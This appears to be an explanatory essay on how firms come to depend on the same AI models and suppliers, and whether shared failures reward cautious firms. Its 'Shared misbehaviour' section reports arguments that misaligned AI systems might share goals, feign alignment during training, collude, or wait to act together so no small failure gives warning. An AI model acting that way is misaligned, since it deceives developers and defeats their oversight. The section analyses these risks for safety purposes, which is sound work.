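The geometric mean describes growth over an endless series of good and bad years, but a firm has to survive the particular series it gets. Libby and Ratcliff note that competition and chance can act faster than the environment changes, so a bet-hedging type can die out before it gains any long-term benefit.

Libby and Ratcliff simulated a population of 1,000 microbes, each in one of two forms, with a 10% chance at every step of a disaster that killed all the microbes in one form. Types with a 10% chance of switching form each time they reproduced nearly always survived 100,000 steps on their own, while types with a chance of 2.5% or less always died out. But when fast and slow switchers shared a population, and successive disasters tended to hit the same form, the slow switchers drove out the fast ones. The remaining microbes were then more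 likely to be wiped out when a disaster finally hit the other form, which the researchers call a form of "evolutionary suicide".

Something similar could happen in a market where the same kind of failure keeps recurring. If every outage for ten years is a short loss of connection, firms that bought a backup connection do well, while firms that also kept staff able to do the work by hand pay more for no added benefit. Competition would push out the firms that kept the staff. The industry would then be badly prepared for a model that kept running but gave wrong answers.

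Rare shocks may also be too weak a force to select for caution in a small population. King and Masel, in *The evolution of bet-hedging adaptations to rare scenarios* (2007), calculated when selection in a finite population favours a type that hedges against a rare environment. One condition is that the population size multiplied by the rate at which the rare environment arrives must exceed √*R*, where *R* is a ratio measuring how strongly selection favours hedging, and 1 means no preference. For ten firms and a 5% yearly risk, the product is only 0.5, which is too low even when *R* is 1. The model maps only loosely onto companies, but ten firms do seem too few for a one-in-twenty-year shock to select reliably for caution.

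Companies also have fixed costs, so they cannot keep shrinking while they wait for a failure. Suppose the cautious firms need at least 30% of the market to cover theirs. If they start with half the market, they fall to 30% after about 23 ordinary years, and the chance of no failure in that time is 31%. If they go out of business, they gain nothing from the next failure, however severe it is.

Investors and managers may give up sooner than that. Wagner (2003), in *Risk management in biological evolution*, studied how organisms come to survive dangers so rare that an individual may never face one, and found almost no theory of the subject in biology. Managers may never face the danger they prepare for either. If a failure has a 5% chance of happening each year, someone who runs a company for five years has a 77% chance of never seeing it. The manager has to defend the cost of the fallback throughout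 those five years.

### Whether they can serve the customers

For a shared shock to favour caution more strongly, the cautious firms must survive it and be large enough to take the customers their rivals have let down. In the running example, a delegating firm's lost business stays lost, but in practice customers who cannot find another supplier may wait for their old one to recover.

Suppose a market has 100 customers. Cautious firms serve 10, and a long failure makes 60% of the delegating firms' 90 customers want to leave. If the cautious firms could take all 54, their share would rise from 10% to 64%. But if they can grow by only half in a year, they take five customers, the other 49 return to the delegating firms once the fault is fixed, and the cautious share rises to only 15%. At the usual rate of decline, the cautious firms lose that gain in about 12 ordinary years. Failures are 19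 years apart on average, so the cautious share shrinks over time even though the cautious firms avoid every failure.

If the cautious firms start with half the market, the same growth limit hardly matters. They can take 25 of the 30 customers who want to leave, which raises their share to 75%, and that gain would take about 30 ordinary years to wear off. So a small group of cautious firms can lose in conditions where a large group would win, and the timing of the first failure matters a great deal.

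How quickly a firm can take on more customers depends on its industry. A software company can often do so quickly by renting more computing power, unless its own supplier is short of it. A hospital or an airline needs more trained staff and equipment, which it cannot get in the week of a failure. Spare capacity would help, but it costs money in ordinary years, so it adds to the disadvantage that cautious firms already have.

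### Copying the survivors

A firm can buy the fallback that kept its competitor running, whereas a plant cannot copy the germination habits of plants that survived a drought. Copying could therefore spread caution much faster than selection does. Managers could even reintroduce caution after every cautious firm has gone, by drawing on an engineering report or the experience of another industry.

It also reduces the reward for early caution. If delegating firms install a fallback within months of a failure, customers have less reason to leave them for good, and the firms that had paid for a fallback for years before the failure keep less of what they gained. A manager who expects this may delegate now and copy later, which is sensible if the firm can survive the first failure.

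Firms can drop precautions as easily as they adopt them, whereas a line of desert plants that holds back 14% of its seeds keeps doing so through a run of wet years. Suppose a failure frightened every delegating firm into caution, and 5% of cautious firms then gave up their precautions each year to save money. After 19 years without another failure, only 38% would still be cautious, even if the firms that gave up caution grew no faster than the others.

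## How rivals come to depend on the same suppliers and models

A shared shock helps cautious firms only if it spares them, which is less likely if they buy from the same suppliers as their careless rivals. Firms can come to share suppliers without anyone intending it. They buy what is cheapest, pick the tool that makes the fewest mistakes, let their own staff's skills lapse and copy other managers in the trade. Most of these pressures affect cautious firms too.

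### Economies of scale

An AI model or a network of data centres costs a great deal to build and comparatively little to extend to one more customer. Suppose a system costs £100 million to build and another £1 million for each customer. A firm that builds its own pays £101 million. A supplier with ten customers can cover its costs by charging each £11 million, and one with a hundred customers needs only £2 million from each. The biggest supplier can undercut the others, so the market tends to end up with a few large suppliers, and hardly any customer builds its own system.

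A cautious firm faces the same prices as its rivals. It can afford people to check the output, but a system of its own would cost about fifty times what its rivals pay, so it will usually add extra checks to a shared system. It could buy from a second supplier for another £2 million, but that supplier may rent its computers from the same cloud company as the first.

Big suppliers may also be more reliable, because they see more faults and have more money to fix them. Whether rivals fail at the same time doesn't change a firm's own chance of failing, so a manager who looks only at that chance will choose the more reliable supplier and ignore the correlation. Delegating firms as a group can also gain from sharing a more reliable supplier. In the running example, they grow by a factor of 1.065 a year when each has an independent 5% risk of failure. If they all moved to one supplier and their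 risk fell to 3%, their long-run growth factor would be 1.067, even though every failure would now hit all of them. The move raises the group's long-run growth if it brings the risk below about 3.2%.

### Choosing the most accurate tool

Even if every tool cost the same, firms would have reason to choose the most accurate one, which is often the same for all of them. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that this can leave firms worse off on average, even if the tool never fails.

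In their model, two employers each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each employer can rank the candidates with its own reviewers or with an algorithm sold by a single vendor. All the rankings contain errors, but the algorithm's contain fewer. The two teams of reviewers make independent errors, whereas two employers who both use the algorithm get the same list. The employers hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

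In a small example of what can go wrong, three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either employer. Errors follow the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely by a constant factor for each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. The reviewers put the best candidate first 57.1% of the time, and the algorithm does so 59.8% of the time. The average value of an employer's hire is then as follows.

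| | Employer uses its own reviewers | Employer uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Rival uses its own reviewers | 1.241 | 1.277 |
| Rival uses the algorithm | 1.229 | 1.236 |

Each employer does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then gets 1.236 instead of the 1.241 it would have had if both had kept their reviewers. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow all the traffic.

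The algorithm helps the employer that hires first, raising the average value of its hire from 1.43 to 1.47. But the employer that hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice, worth 1.00 on average. With independent reviewers, the second employer would have reassessed the remaining candidates and hired someone worth 1.05 on average, so it loses more than the first employer gains.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate the reviewers are, some more accurate algorithm will produce this result if two conditions hold. The first is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate in each is still better, on average, than the second candidate in the same ranking. An employer hiring second therefore prefers an independent ranking to a shared one of equal accuracy. The other condition is that an employer hiring second does better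 if the first employer used a less accurate ranking, because that employer more often leaves a good candidate behind.

The proof starts with an employer whose rival uses the algorithm. If the algorithm is only as accurate as the reviewers, this employer prefers its reviewers. If the algorithm is nearly perfect, the employer prefers the algorithm. At some accuracy in between, it does equally well with either. By the second condition, it would do better than this if both employers used reviewers. Making the algorithm very slightly more accurate therefore gives both employers a definite reason to adopt it, but still leaves both worse off than if they had both used reviewers.

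The harm is usually small. In the example with three candidates, it occurs only if the algorithm puts the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Both employers gain from sharing an algorithm that is more accurate than that, and at least one will want to keep its reviewers if the algorithm is less accurate. Kleinberg and Raghavan give one example with a 4% loss and another, with three employers, in which the average hire is worth 0.551 instead of 0.552. They can construct much worse cases. But they also describe a standard ranking model in which sharing makes no difference, and a case with fifteen candidates in which an employer does better by using the same algorithm as its rival.

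The table shows how selection can work against an employer that opts out of a shared algorithm. If one of two employers using the algorithm goes back to its own reviewers, the average value of its hire drops from 1.236 to 1.229, while its rival's rises from 1.236 to 1.277. Competition can therefore push firms towards a shared tool even when they would be better off without it. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that the damage may also be hard to notice if no shock draws attention to it.

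### Whether monoculture is as harmful as its critics think

Raghavan has since written a partial defence of monoculture with the philosopher Brian Hedden. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), they argue that several familiar objections fail and that the better ones are not decisive.

The best-known objection to monoculture is that an applicant whom the shared algorithm ranks low will get no job anywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that employers with identical lists cannot all hire the same person, so most of them have to go further down the list. If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people go without a job under any system. Monoculture may change which ten, but whether it is more likely to shut out a whole social group depends on assumptions about the algorithms' biases. Hedden and Raghavan also consider whether monoculture leaves people too little room to improve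 their prospects, or makes it too easy to game the system, and find arguments on both sides.

They take the loss of information more seriously. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, employers with independent estimates hire better people than employers who share one estimate of similar quality. But the best results come from a shared system that averages all the independent estimates. Such a system may be impractical, because somebody still has to produce the separate estimates. On the other hand, independent judgement is less independent than the models assume. Hiring managers at different firms tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a foreign accent, so they make many of the same mistakes without sharing any software. (Different AI models also make many of the same mistakes.)

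Market forces limit the damage, since a firm can profit by finding good candidates its rivals' shared list missed. Hedden and Raghavan cite a proof that, when firms choose freely between shared and independent rankings, the best possible total is at most twice what they achieve. In most cases the gap is much smaller. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which derives such a bound for hiring markets, likewise concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

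Hedden and Raghavan think the strongest objection to monoculture is that it discourages exploration. People who pool their experience and always choose what looks best so far may give up on a good option after some early bad luck. If they are split into groups that don't share results, one group may have better luck with that option and keep using it. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, a single group is more likely than several separate ones to misjudge which of two options is better. An industry could drop a safer supplier this way after a bad first year and never learn that it was safer. In practice, the problem is probably milder than in the model, because many online platforms experiment on purpose and customers with unusual tastes try things that others would not.

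Common-mode failure remains a worry despite their defence. They mention the comparison with single-crop farming, but the objections they assess are about exclusion, agency and the quality of decisions when everything is working. The averaged system that does best in their simulations would still stop every employer if it went down. Their argument from scarcity also doesn't apply to technology suppliers. Employers have to make different choices because only one of them can hire a given candidate, but thousands of firms can rent from the same cloud company.

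### Lost skill and the cost of going back

A firm that regrets depending on a supplier can go back to doing the work itself only if its staff still know how. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, put this problem into a model of a financial market. Investment firms in the model choose between AI forecasts and human judgement. The AI forecasts share part of their error, because the systems behind them have similar designs and training data. Human forecasters make independent errors, but they get worse with disuse:

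next period's error variance = this period's error variance × (1 + *κd*)

Here *d* is the weight a firm puts on AI, from 0 to 1, and *κ* is the rate at which skill decays. If *κ* were 5% a year and a firm relied on AI completely (*d* = 1), the variance of its staff's errors would rise by 63% in ten years. Managers also feel pressure to conform, because one who departs from the consensus and does badly may lose their job.

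Meng and Chen show that, under these assumptions, the market can settle in a monoculture if the pressure to conform is strong enough, even though a more varied market would be better for everyone. In their model, the market can jump from a mixture of methods to mostly AI once the pressure passes a critical level. To restore the mixture, the pressure then has to fall below that level. The longer firms have relied on AI, the further it has to fall, because human judgement has become a worse alternative in the meantime.

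They also state a theorem that if skill, or something like it, did not decay over time, the market would go back as soon as conditions did. The theorem seems to need an additional assumption, because their model can have two stable outcomes under the same conditions, one mixed and one mostly AI. Unless some rule determines which one occurs, a market that has moved to AI could stay there just because everyone in it has moved, even if no one has lost any skill. So a monoculture may be hard to reverse for reasons besides skill decay.

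The theorems assume that skill decays. Meng and Chen base this assumption on research into how people forget, including work on airline pilots whose skills declined with automation. Their own data measure how similar investors' portfolios are, not whether skill decays. In the quarterly filings of large American investment managers, average similarity rose from 0.089 before late 2016 to 0.100 afterward, on a scale where 1 means identical portfolios. The average overlap between managers' ten largest holdings rose from 38% to 52%.

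Other changes, such as the growth of index funds, could also make portfolios more alike. Meng and Chen try to rule these out with statistical controls and call their causal evidence suggestive. They measure skill loss only indirectly, from the wording of investment advisers' disclosures. Their estimate that AI makes extreme market losses 18% to 54% larger comes from putting rough estimates into the model's formula, and their minute-by-minute figures for crashes are simulated. In a simulation of 500 institutions, AI's share rose from 10% to about 40%, well short of a monoculture. They also report that switching to a monoculture takes about eight simulated years and switching back takes more than fifteen.

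Even without good measurements of skill loss, it is a problem for any firm that falls back on its staff when automation fails. People who spend their days approving automated decisions may not be able to make those decisions themselves. In the running example, cautious firms had to escape more than about 72% of shared failures to come out ahead, and a manual fallback that nobody practises could easily fall short of that. Regular practice would help, but it takes staff away from other work.

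### Managers whom others judge against their peers

Managers who pick suppliers also consider their own careers. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that managers who care about their reputation may copy other managers' investments and ignore their own information. This can be rational for the manager even though it is wasteful for society.

The reason is that a manager who fails alongside others can share the blame. Suppose half of all managers are able, but nobody can tell which ones. Able managers all see the same evidence, which points to the right choice 80% of the time, while the others guess. Two managers each choose a supplier, and outsiders assume that both followed their own judgment. Once the results are in, outsiders would estimate the probability that a manager is able as follows.

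| | Made the same choice as the other manager | Made a different choice |
|---|---|---|
| The choice was right | 65% | 53% |
| The choice was wrong | 46% | 13% |

A manager whose supplier fails looks much worse if a rival's manager chose a different one. If both chose the same supplier, outsiders can blame the failure on misleading evidence that would have fooled any able manager. Because able managers tend to agree, even a successful choice looks better if the rival's manager made it too. So a manager who privately suspects that the popular supplier is risky still has a reason to choose it.

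In this example, managers share the blame only because able managers see the same evidence. If their errors were independent, outsiders would put the probability that a manager who chose wrongly is able at 29%, whatever the other manager did. However, Ottaviani and Sørensen's *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment* shows that Scharfstein and Stein's model produces herding without this correlation, except in degenerate cases. Roughly, this is because the first manager's choice is evidence about the right answer, and the second manager wants to appear well informed.

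Reputation can also affect when firms admit that something has gone wrong. Rajan (1994), in *Why Bank Credit Policies Fluctuate*, argued that bank managers with short horizons hide bad loans in good times, for example by lending struggling borrowers more money so they can keep up their payments. A bank that admits large losses on its own looks badly run. The same admission hurts its reputation much less when borrowers everywhere are in trouble, so managers prefer to wait until other banks admit losses too. Rajan found support for the theory in the New England banking crisis of the early 1990s. But this evidence comes from one crisis in one region, and a slump would produce bad loans at many banks at once even if no manager cared about reputation.

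If managers treat faulty automation the same way, a firm that finds errors in its system may keep quiet until its competitors report similar ones. Failures that began separately would then become public at the same time and look like a single shared failure. Customers would not learn which firm had trouble first, and other firms would miss an early warning.

Other institutions may add to the pressure to conform. Courts can treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, and managers may expect a rescue if enough firms get into trouble together. But conformity can also encourage caution. If most firms in an industry already kept a fallback, a manager who dropped it and then had an outage would fail alone.

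### How concentrated supply is in British finance

British financial regulators have collected some of the best figures on this kind of dependence. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published their fourth AI survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, including banks, insurers and investment firms, and 105 of them completed the full survey. The table compares the results with those of the previous survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024).

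| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI systems that came from third parties | 33% | 39% |
| Share of systems firms rated highly material that came from third parties | 35% | 53% |
| Share of the three largest cloud providers | 73% | 79% |

Third parties supplied only 17% of AI uses in 2022. The increase since 2024 is steepest for the systems that firms consider most important. The last row is a rough comparison, because the 2026 figure is a share of reported cloud and computing relationships, while the 2024 figure is a share of the cloud providers that firms named. The regulators also warn against comparing years directly, because different firms took part and the survey's scope changed. The respondents are a small fraction of the firms that the two regulators oversee, and they reported on themselves.

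The three providers' 79% share is divided among them, so an outage at one would affect only part of it. If they were equally large, each would have about 26% of the relationships, and most relationships would be unaffected. Firms that used a different provider could then win customers, whether or not they had been careful.

Few firms seem able to judge how careful their suppliers are. 凤凰网's *英国央行调查：80%金融机构已用AI智能体，仅2%赋予高自主权* (2026), a Chinese news report on the survey, reports that 24% of firms claim a deep understanding of their third-party systems and 81% rely mainly on the supplier's own assurances about safety. A firm that wants to be cautious but has only those assurances knows little more about its exposure than its rivals do. DIGIT reports that 94% of the firms that completed the full survey had firm-wide AI policies or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring.

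These firms have not yet handed many of their most sensitive decisions to AI. Of those that completed the full survey, 80% used AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks for their users, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. If a supplier failed now, the staff who make those decisions would probably have less information and more work, but they would have recent practice at making them.

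## How often different AI models fail in the same way

A firm that uses a different AI supplier from its rivals may keep working when their supplier has an outage. Using a different supplier helps much less if the two suppliers' models make the same mistakes. If a lender's model approves the same bad loans as every other lender's, the lender will lose money when the others do, whichever company supplied its model.

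### Two ways to measure shared mistakes

*Error correlation* measures how strongly two models tend to be wrong on the same questions. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same questions. *Agreement when both are wrong* is how often two models give the same wrong answer to a question they both get wrong.

Suppose two models each get 200 out of 1,000 questions wrong, and every question has one right answer and three wrong ones. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 40 questions (20% of 20%). If they also picked among the wrong answers at random, they would give the same wrong answer to a third of those 40, or about 13. Suppose instead that both are wrong on 100 questions and give the same wrong answer to 60 of them. Their error correlation is then (0.10 − 0.04) ÷ (0.20 × 0.80), or 0.375, and when both are wrong they agree 60%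 of the time, rather than the 33% expected by chance.

The difference matters to a cautious firm that runs two models and has an employee check every case where they disagree. Of the first model's 200 mistakes, the employee never sees the ones where the second model gives the same wrong answer. There are 13 of these if the models err independently and 60 if their errors are correlated.

### The same wrong answers on tests

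*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. In another dataset, 349 open models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When two of these models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time on average, compared with about 13% by chance.

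However, models would probably pick the same wrong answer more often than chance predicts even if their developers had trained them very differently, because people who write multiple-choice questions include plausible wrong answers. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to being right.

When two of the 71 models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 2.2 percentage points more often if they came from the same company, after adjusting for accuracy. The rate was about 13.5 points higher if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Among the open models, a shared company added 6.6 points and a shared architecture 7.6, while the same increase in accuracy added only about 5. Buying from different companies therefore helps somewhat, but a firm that uses two highly accurate models should expect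 them to agree on more of their joint errors than two mediocre models would.

Models sold by different companies may also be nearly identical. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A firm that bought one as a backup for the other would have gained almost nothing except protection from an outage.

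Shared mistakes also make one AI system a poor check on another. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark other models' answers, it scored the less accurate models too highly, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

A firm could use more than two suppliers, so it matters how often all of them are wrong at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested up to 67 models from 21 providers, including leading systems available in mid-2026. The programming test used 18 of the models, and the multiple-choice science test used 52.

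| Test | Questions | Questions every model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 330 | 17 (5.2%) |
| Harder mathematics | 298 | 13 (4.4%) |
| Competitive programming | 63 | 5 (7.9%) |
| Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 130 | 0 |
| Graduate-level science, without answer options | 79 | 10 (12.7%) |

On MATH-500, the best single model got about 54 questions wrong. Every other model was also wrong on 17 of those, so switching suppliers would not have helped with about a third of the best model's mistakes. For the other two-thirds, at least one model had the right answer, but a firm would have had to know which one. Chen tried four automatic ways of picking a model for each question, using 15 models on an easier set of tests. None clearly beat using the best model every time.

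These percentages are based on few questions. With only 17 joint failures, the true rate on MATH-500 could plausibly be from 3% to 8%. Chen also graded the mathematics automatically, so a mistake in the answer key could make every model look wrong on that question.

The science results depend heavily on the form of the test. The 79 questions in the last row also appeared in multiple-choice form, where each question got a correct answer from at least one model. Luck probably explains much of this. If 52 models guessed at random among four options, they would all be wrong only about once in three million questions. Multiple-choice tests can therefore hide failures shared by a large group of models, and few business decisions come with a fixed list of options.

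Error correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often the whole group fails together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time and every pair has a correlation of zero. All three might fail together 25% of the time, or never. The rate is 25% if either exactly one model is wrong or all three are, with the four possible patterns equally likely. It is zero if either exactly two models are wrong or none is, again with four equally likely patterns.

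Correlations between pairs of models seem to underestimate how often all the models fail together. A standard formula based on these correlations predicted that all 67 models would be wrong on 2.1% of the MATH-500 questions, less than half the actual figure. Chen explains the gap with a statistical model in which every system gets certain questions wrong and errors on the rest are independent. This resembles the beta-factor model for pumps, in which adding pumps never removes the shared part of the risk.

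Among 15 models, Chen also found an average error correlation of 0.53 between models from the same company and 0.46 between models from different companies. On a harder test, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38. As in the larger comparison by Kim and colleagues, errors overlapped less between companies, but most of the overlap remained.

### Commercial systems that fail the same people

Commercial products show similar patterns. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes a study of nine commercial systems, three each for text, images and speech, with 1.7 million data points from 2020 to 2022. In every setting, the competing systems all succeeded or all failed more often than expected by chance. When one system became more accurate, the improvement mostly helped people whom the other systems already handled correctly.

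If no voice assistant understands a customer's way of speaking, that customer has no better product to switch to. A company that fixed the problem could win those customers, but most of the improvements in the study fixed other problems.

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied hiring recommendations using records of 4 million applications to 156 employers. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that has applicants play computer games and scores the results. Among people who applied for four jobs, 10% got no recommendation for any of them. If each decision had been independent, with the average rejection rate of 42%, the figure would have been about 3%. Among people who applied for ten jobs, 4% got no recommendation, compared with roughly 0.02% under the same assumption.

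Pymetrics trained models for each client, and only 42 of its 555 models served more than one company, though a single model could cover several jobs. But the models all used results from largely the same games, and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for up to 330 days. An applicant who played badly once could therefore be rejected for many jobs. Two companies that buy different models but feed them the same data may have a similar problem.

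Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large American companies. Those companies did not all use the same screening vendor, and their rejections looked independent. The contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because the researchers designed the applications to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so employers who judged them separately would still often reject the same people. Some of the shared rejections at pymetrics may therefore be correct, or at least not caused by the vendor.

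A simulation by Kim and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of switching models. Twenty firms ranked the same applicants for the same job, and each interviewed the top quarter. If all the firms used one model, 75% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used different models, about 20% got none, compared with the 0.3% who would get none if the firms chose at random. Using different models therefore prevented most of the shared rejections, and some of the applicants whom every firm still rejected may have been unsuitable.

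### Shared information

Which company made the models seemed to matter less in trading. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* compares how seven AI models trade in 64 market situations, excluding the part of each model's trading that responds to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. Pairs of more capable models were more alike, but coming from the same company made no clear difference. The study could easily have missed a modest effect, because seven models make only 21 pairs and few of those pairs came from the same company.

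This correlation limits how much variety can help. If *N* models each have variance *σ*² in the leftover part of their trading, and the average correlation between them is *ρ*, then

variance of their average = *ρσ*² + (1 − *ρ*)*σ*² ÷ *N*

Adding models shrinks only the second term. In the experiment, *σ*² was 0.021 and the first term was 0.010, so averaging two models would cut the variance by about a quarter, and averaging ten would cut it by just under half. Adding more than ten would reduce it very little further.

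Acting alike is not always harmful. In simulated markets, prices followed the true value more closely as AI traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random. But when researchers gave every trader commentary claiming that the reported value was 25% to 30% too high, prices in markets with only AI traders strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as in markets with only random traders. The commentary misled all three models tested, two from Anthropic and one from Google, so a firm that switched from one to another would probably have made the same bad trades.

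*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) found a similar pattern in a simulated freight market where fifty customers used AI agents to choose among twenty carriers. On the first day, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had the same favourite carrier, which attracted up to 76% of the requests. Dividing the customers among the three companies' models had no clearly detectable effect on market concentration. Showing the agents how much capacity each carrier had left reduced concentration by a third. Without this information, the agents lacked a reason to choose differently, so they had not necessarily judged the carriers badly.

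### From shared mistakes to a shared bad day

These figures don't measure how likely competing firms are to fail on the same day, because every model in a benchmark gets the same questions, whereas firms deal with different customers at different times. Suppose ten lenders use ten different models that all misjudge the same 5% of applicants. If such applicants arrive at a steady rate, every lender makes a few bad loans each week and none has a disastrous week. The mistakes become a running cost that gives no lender an advantage, unless some have staff who catch them.

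The mistakes become a shock only if they cause losses at the same time. A new kind of fraud might reach every lender in the same week, or a false news story might reach every trading firm in the same minute, as in the simulated market. Loans that lenders approved over several years could all go bad in one recession. How likely this is depends as much on the business as on the models, and test scores don't measure it.

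Benchmarks are an even worse guide to outages, which can depend on where models run. Two models in the same data centre may go down together even if their errors are very different. If they run on separate computers, one may keep working when the other stops, even if both always give the same wrong answers.

### Shared misbehaviour

Models might also share faults that are more serious than wrong answers. An AI system is *aligned* if it pursues the goals its developers intend, and *misaligned* if it pursues others. Some AI safety researchers expect advanced systems to be about equally aligned. If they are right, a firm with a misaligned system could not fix the problem by switching suppliers.

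One argument for expecting different AI models to fail in the same way is that training a leading model is so expensive that most organisations will use copies or lightly adapted versions of a few models. Competitors that do train their own will tend to imitate whatever method worked first, because a failed attempt is so expensive. Developers will also use existing systems to help build the next ones, which could pass on the same goals. If all this is right, well-behaved and badly behaved systems will rarely exist side by side. Misaligned systems might also wait until they could act together, in which case no small failure would give warning beforehand.

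Critics reply that similar training methods need not produce similar goals. Companies adapt models to different tasks with different data, and this later training could change how a system behaves outside its task. Defenders of the argument answer that later training mostly directs a general system towards a particular job without changing its underlying goals. Critics also expect early warnings, because a system may try to deceive people before it can do so successfully. If developers learn from such failures, later systems should differ from earlier ones.

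Some evidence supports the critics' point that later training can make copies of the same model fail differently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) discusses experiments in which models trained to write insecure code began to misbehave in unrelated areas as well. One customer could therefore spoil its own copy of a model while its rivals' copies kept working properly. Because that customer would fail alone, it could lose business to its rivals in the usual way.

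The methods that developers use to prevent misbehaviour may share weaknesses. Dung and Mai compare seven alignment methods against seven conditions under which a method might fail. Three of the methods are cheap and fit easily into current training: training a model to favour answers that people rate highly, doing the same with ratings from an AI system, and having a weaker system supervise a stronger one. All three could fail under the same five conditions, for example if a model learns early in training to pretend to be aligned, or if judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. Rival developers that all rely on these methods could therefore release models with the same fault.

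Adding safeguards, like adding backup pumps, helps less when they can all fail from the same cause. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If 1% of each safeguard's failures come from a cause shared by all ten, they all fail together about once in a thousand times.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They judged each combination by argument, without experiments, and some of the judgements are shaky. For example, they list one method in their table as not vulnerable to deception or to collusion between AI systems, but warn in the text that it may be vulnerable to both.

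### What could make failures less alike

Training models on separate data should reduce shared failures most when the errors come from the data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies this mathematically for yes-or-no decisions. If a model trained on a random sample has a 10% chance of misjudging a particular person, two models trained on separate samples both misjudge that person only 1% of the time. Training twice on the same sample can also help if the error came from randomness in training. But if the sample contains nobody like that person, training on it again will not supply the missing information.

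For example, suppose a group makes up one in a thousand people. A sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of including none of them, and for a sample of 5,000 the chance is less than 1%. These results assume that developers can draw independent samples. Companies that collect much of the same text from the internet cannot assume their samples are independent. Cohen and colleagues do not test their theory on commercial models.

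Some experimental evidence supports mixing models, but only when they are about equally good. When Chen combined answers from different models of similar quality, the combined answers were right 2.7 percentage points more often, on average, than repeated answers from the best model. When Chen let three randomly chosen models vote on a hard test, the result was 10 points worse than using the best of the three, because two weaker models could outvote it. In the hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, employers also did best with the latest models, which were more accurate than a random selection but made more of the same mistakes.

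Alignment methods involve a similar trade-off. Dung and Mai suggest combining debate and representation engineering, which have only one of the seven weaknesses in common. In debate, AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. Representation engineering detects and changes patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice. Two other methods avoid most of the weaknesses in theory, but they would cost so much or perform so much worse that competing companies probably would not adopt them.

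Checks that do not use AI can catch a mistake even if every model makes it. In Chen's programming test, a computer ran each program to see whether it worked. A firm that did the same would have learned that all 18 models had failed on five of the problems. It could have held back the faulty programs, though it would still have needed someone to write working ones. Many decisions have no such test. For example, a lender cannot run a loan application to see whether the borrower will repay.

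People are the most obvious alternative to AI models, and a little evidence suggests that they make different mistakes. Stanford HAI reports a comparison of three AI models and two dermatologists on 656 images of skin conditions. The models failed or succeeded together more often than chance on darker skin and slightly less often than chance on lighter skin, while the dermatologists showed no such difference. However, two dermatologists are too few to represent their profession, and people can share biases too, as hiring managers at different firms have many of the same ones.

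These studies compare the accuracy of people and machines on the same cases, but they don't test whether employees could take over when an automated system stops. Even if employees had the skills, there might be too few of them. The average job in the pymetrics data drew 2,404 applications, which would take one person about 200 hours to read at five minutes each.

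## Who lost ground in shared technology failures

Benchmarks can measure how similar AI models are, but we can learn which firms lose customers only from real failures. Several recent failures stopped many competing firms at once. The main questions about each are which firms it hit, whether any competitor escaped it, whether those that escaped gained lasting business, and whether anyone helped the victims. Most of these failures did not involve AI, but firms come to share AI suppliers for much the same reasons they share other suppliers.

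Each failure also affects two markets. Hospitals that use the same payments company compete with one another for patients, while the payments company competes with other payments companies for hospitals. If the company's system breaks down, its customers are all disrupted together, but its rivals keep working. A careless supplier could therefore lose business to its rivals without careful customers gaining any advantage over careless ones.

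### The Change Healthcare attack

Change Healthcare, part of UnitedHealth Group, is a clearinghouse, which passes payment claims from hospitals, doctors and pharmacies to health insurers. A ransomware attack on 21 February 2024 shut down its services. According to Reuters' *UnitedHealth tech unit's rivals say new, post-hack customers are staying* (2024), Change processed about half of American medical claims, for about 900,000 physicians, 33,000 pharmacies and 5,500 hospitals. Many doctors struggled for months to get paid. UnitedHealth estimated that the attack would cost it up to $2.45 billion that year.

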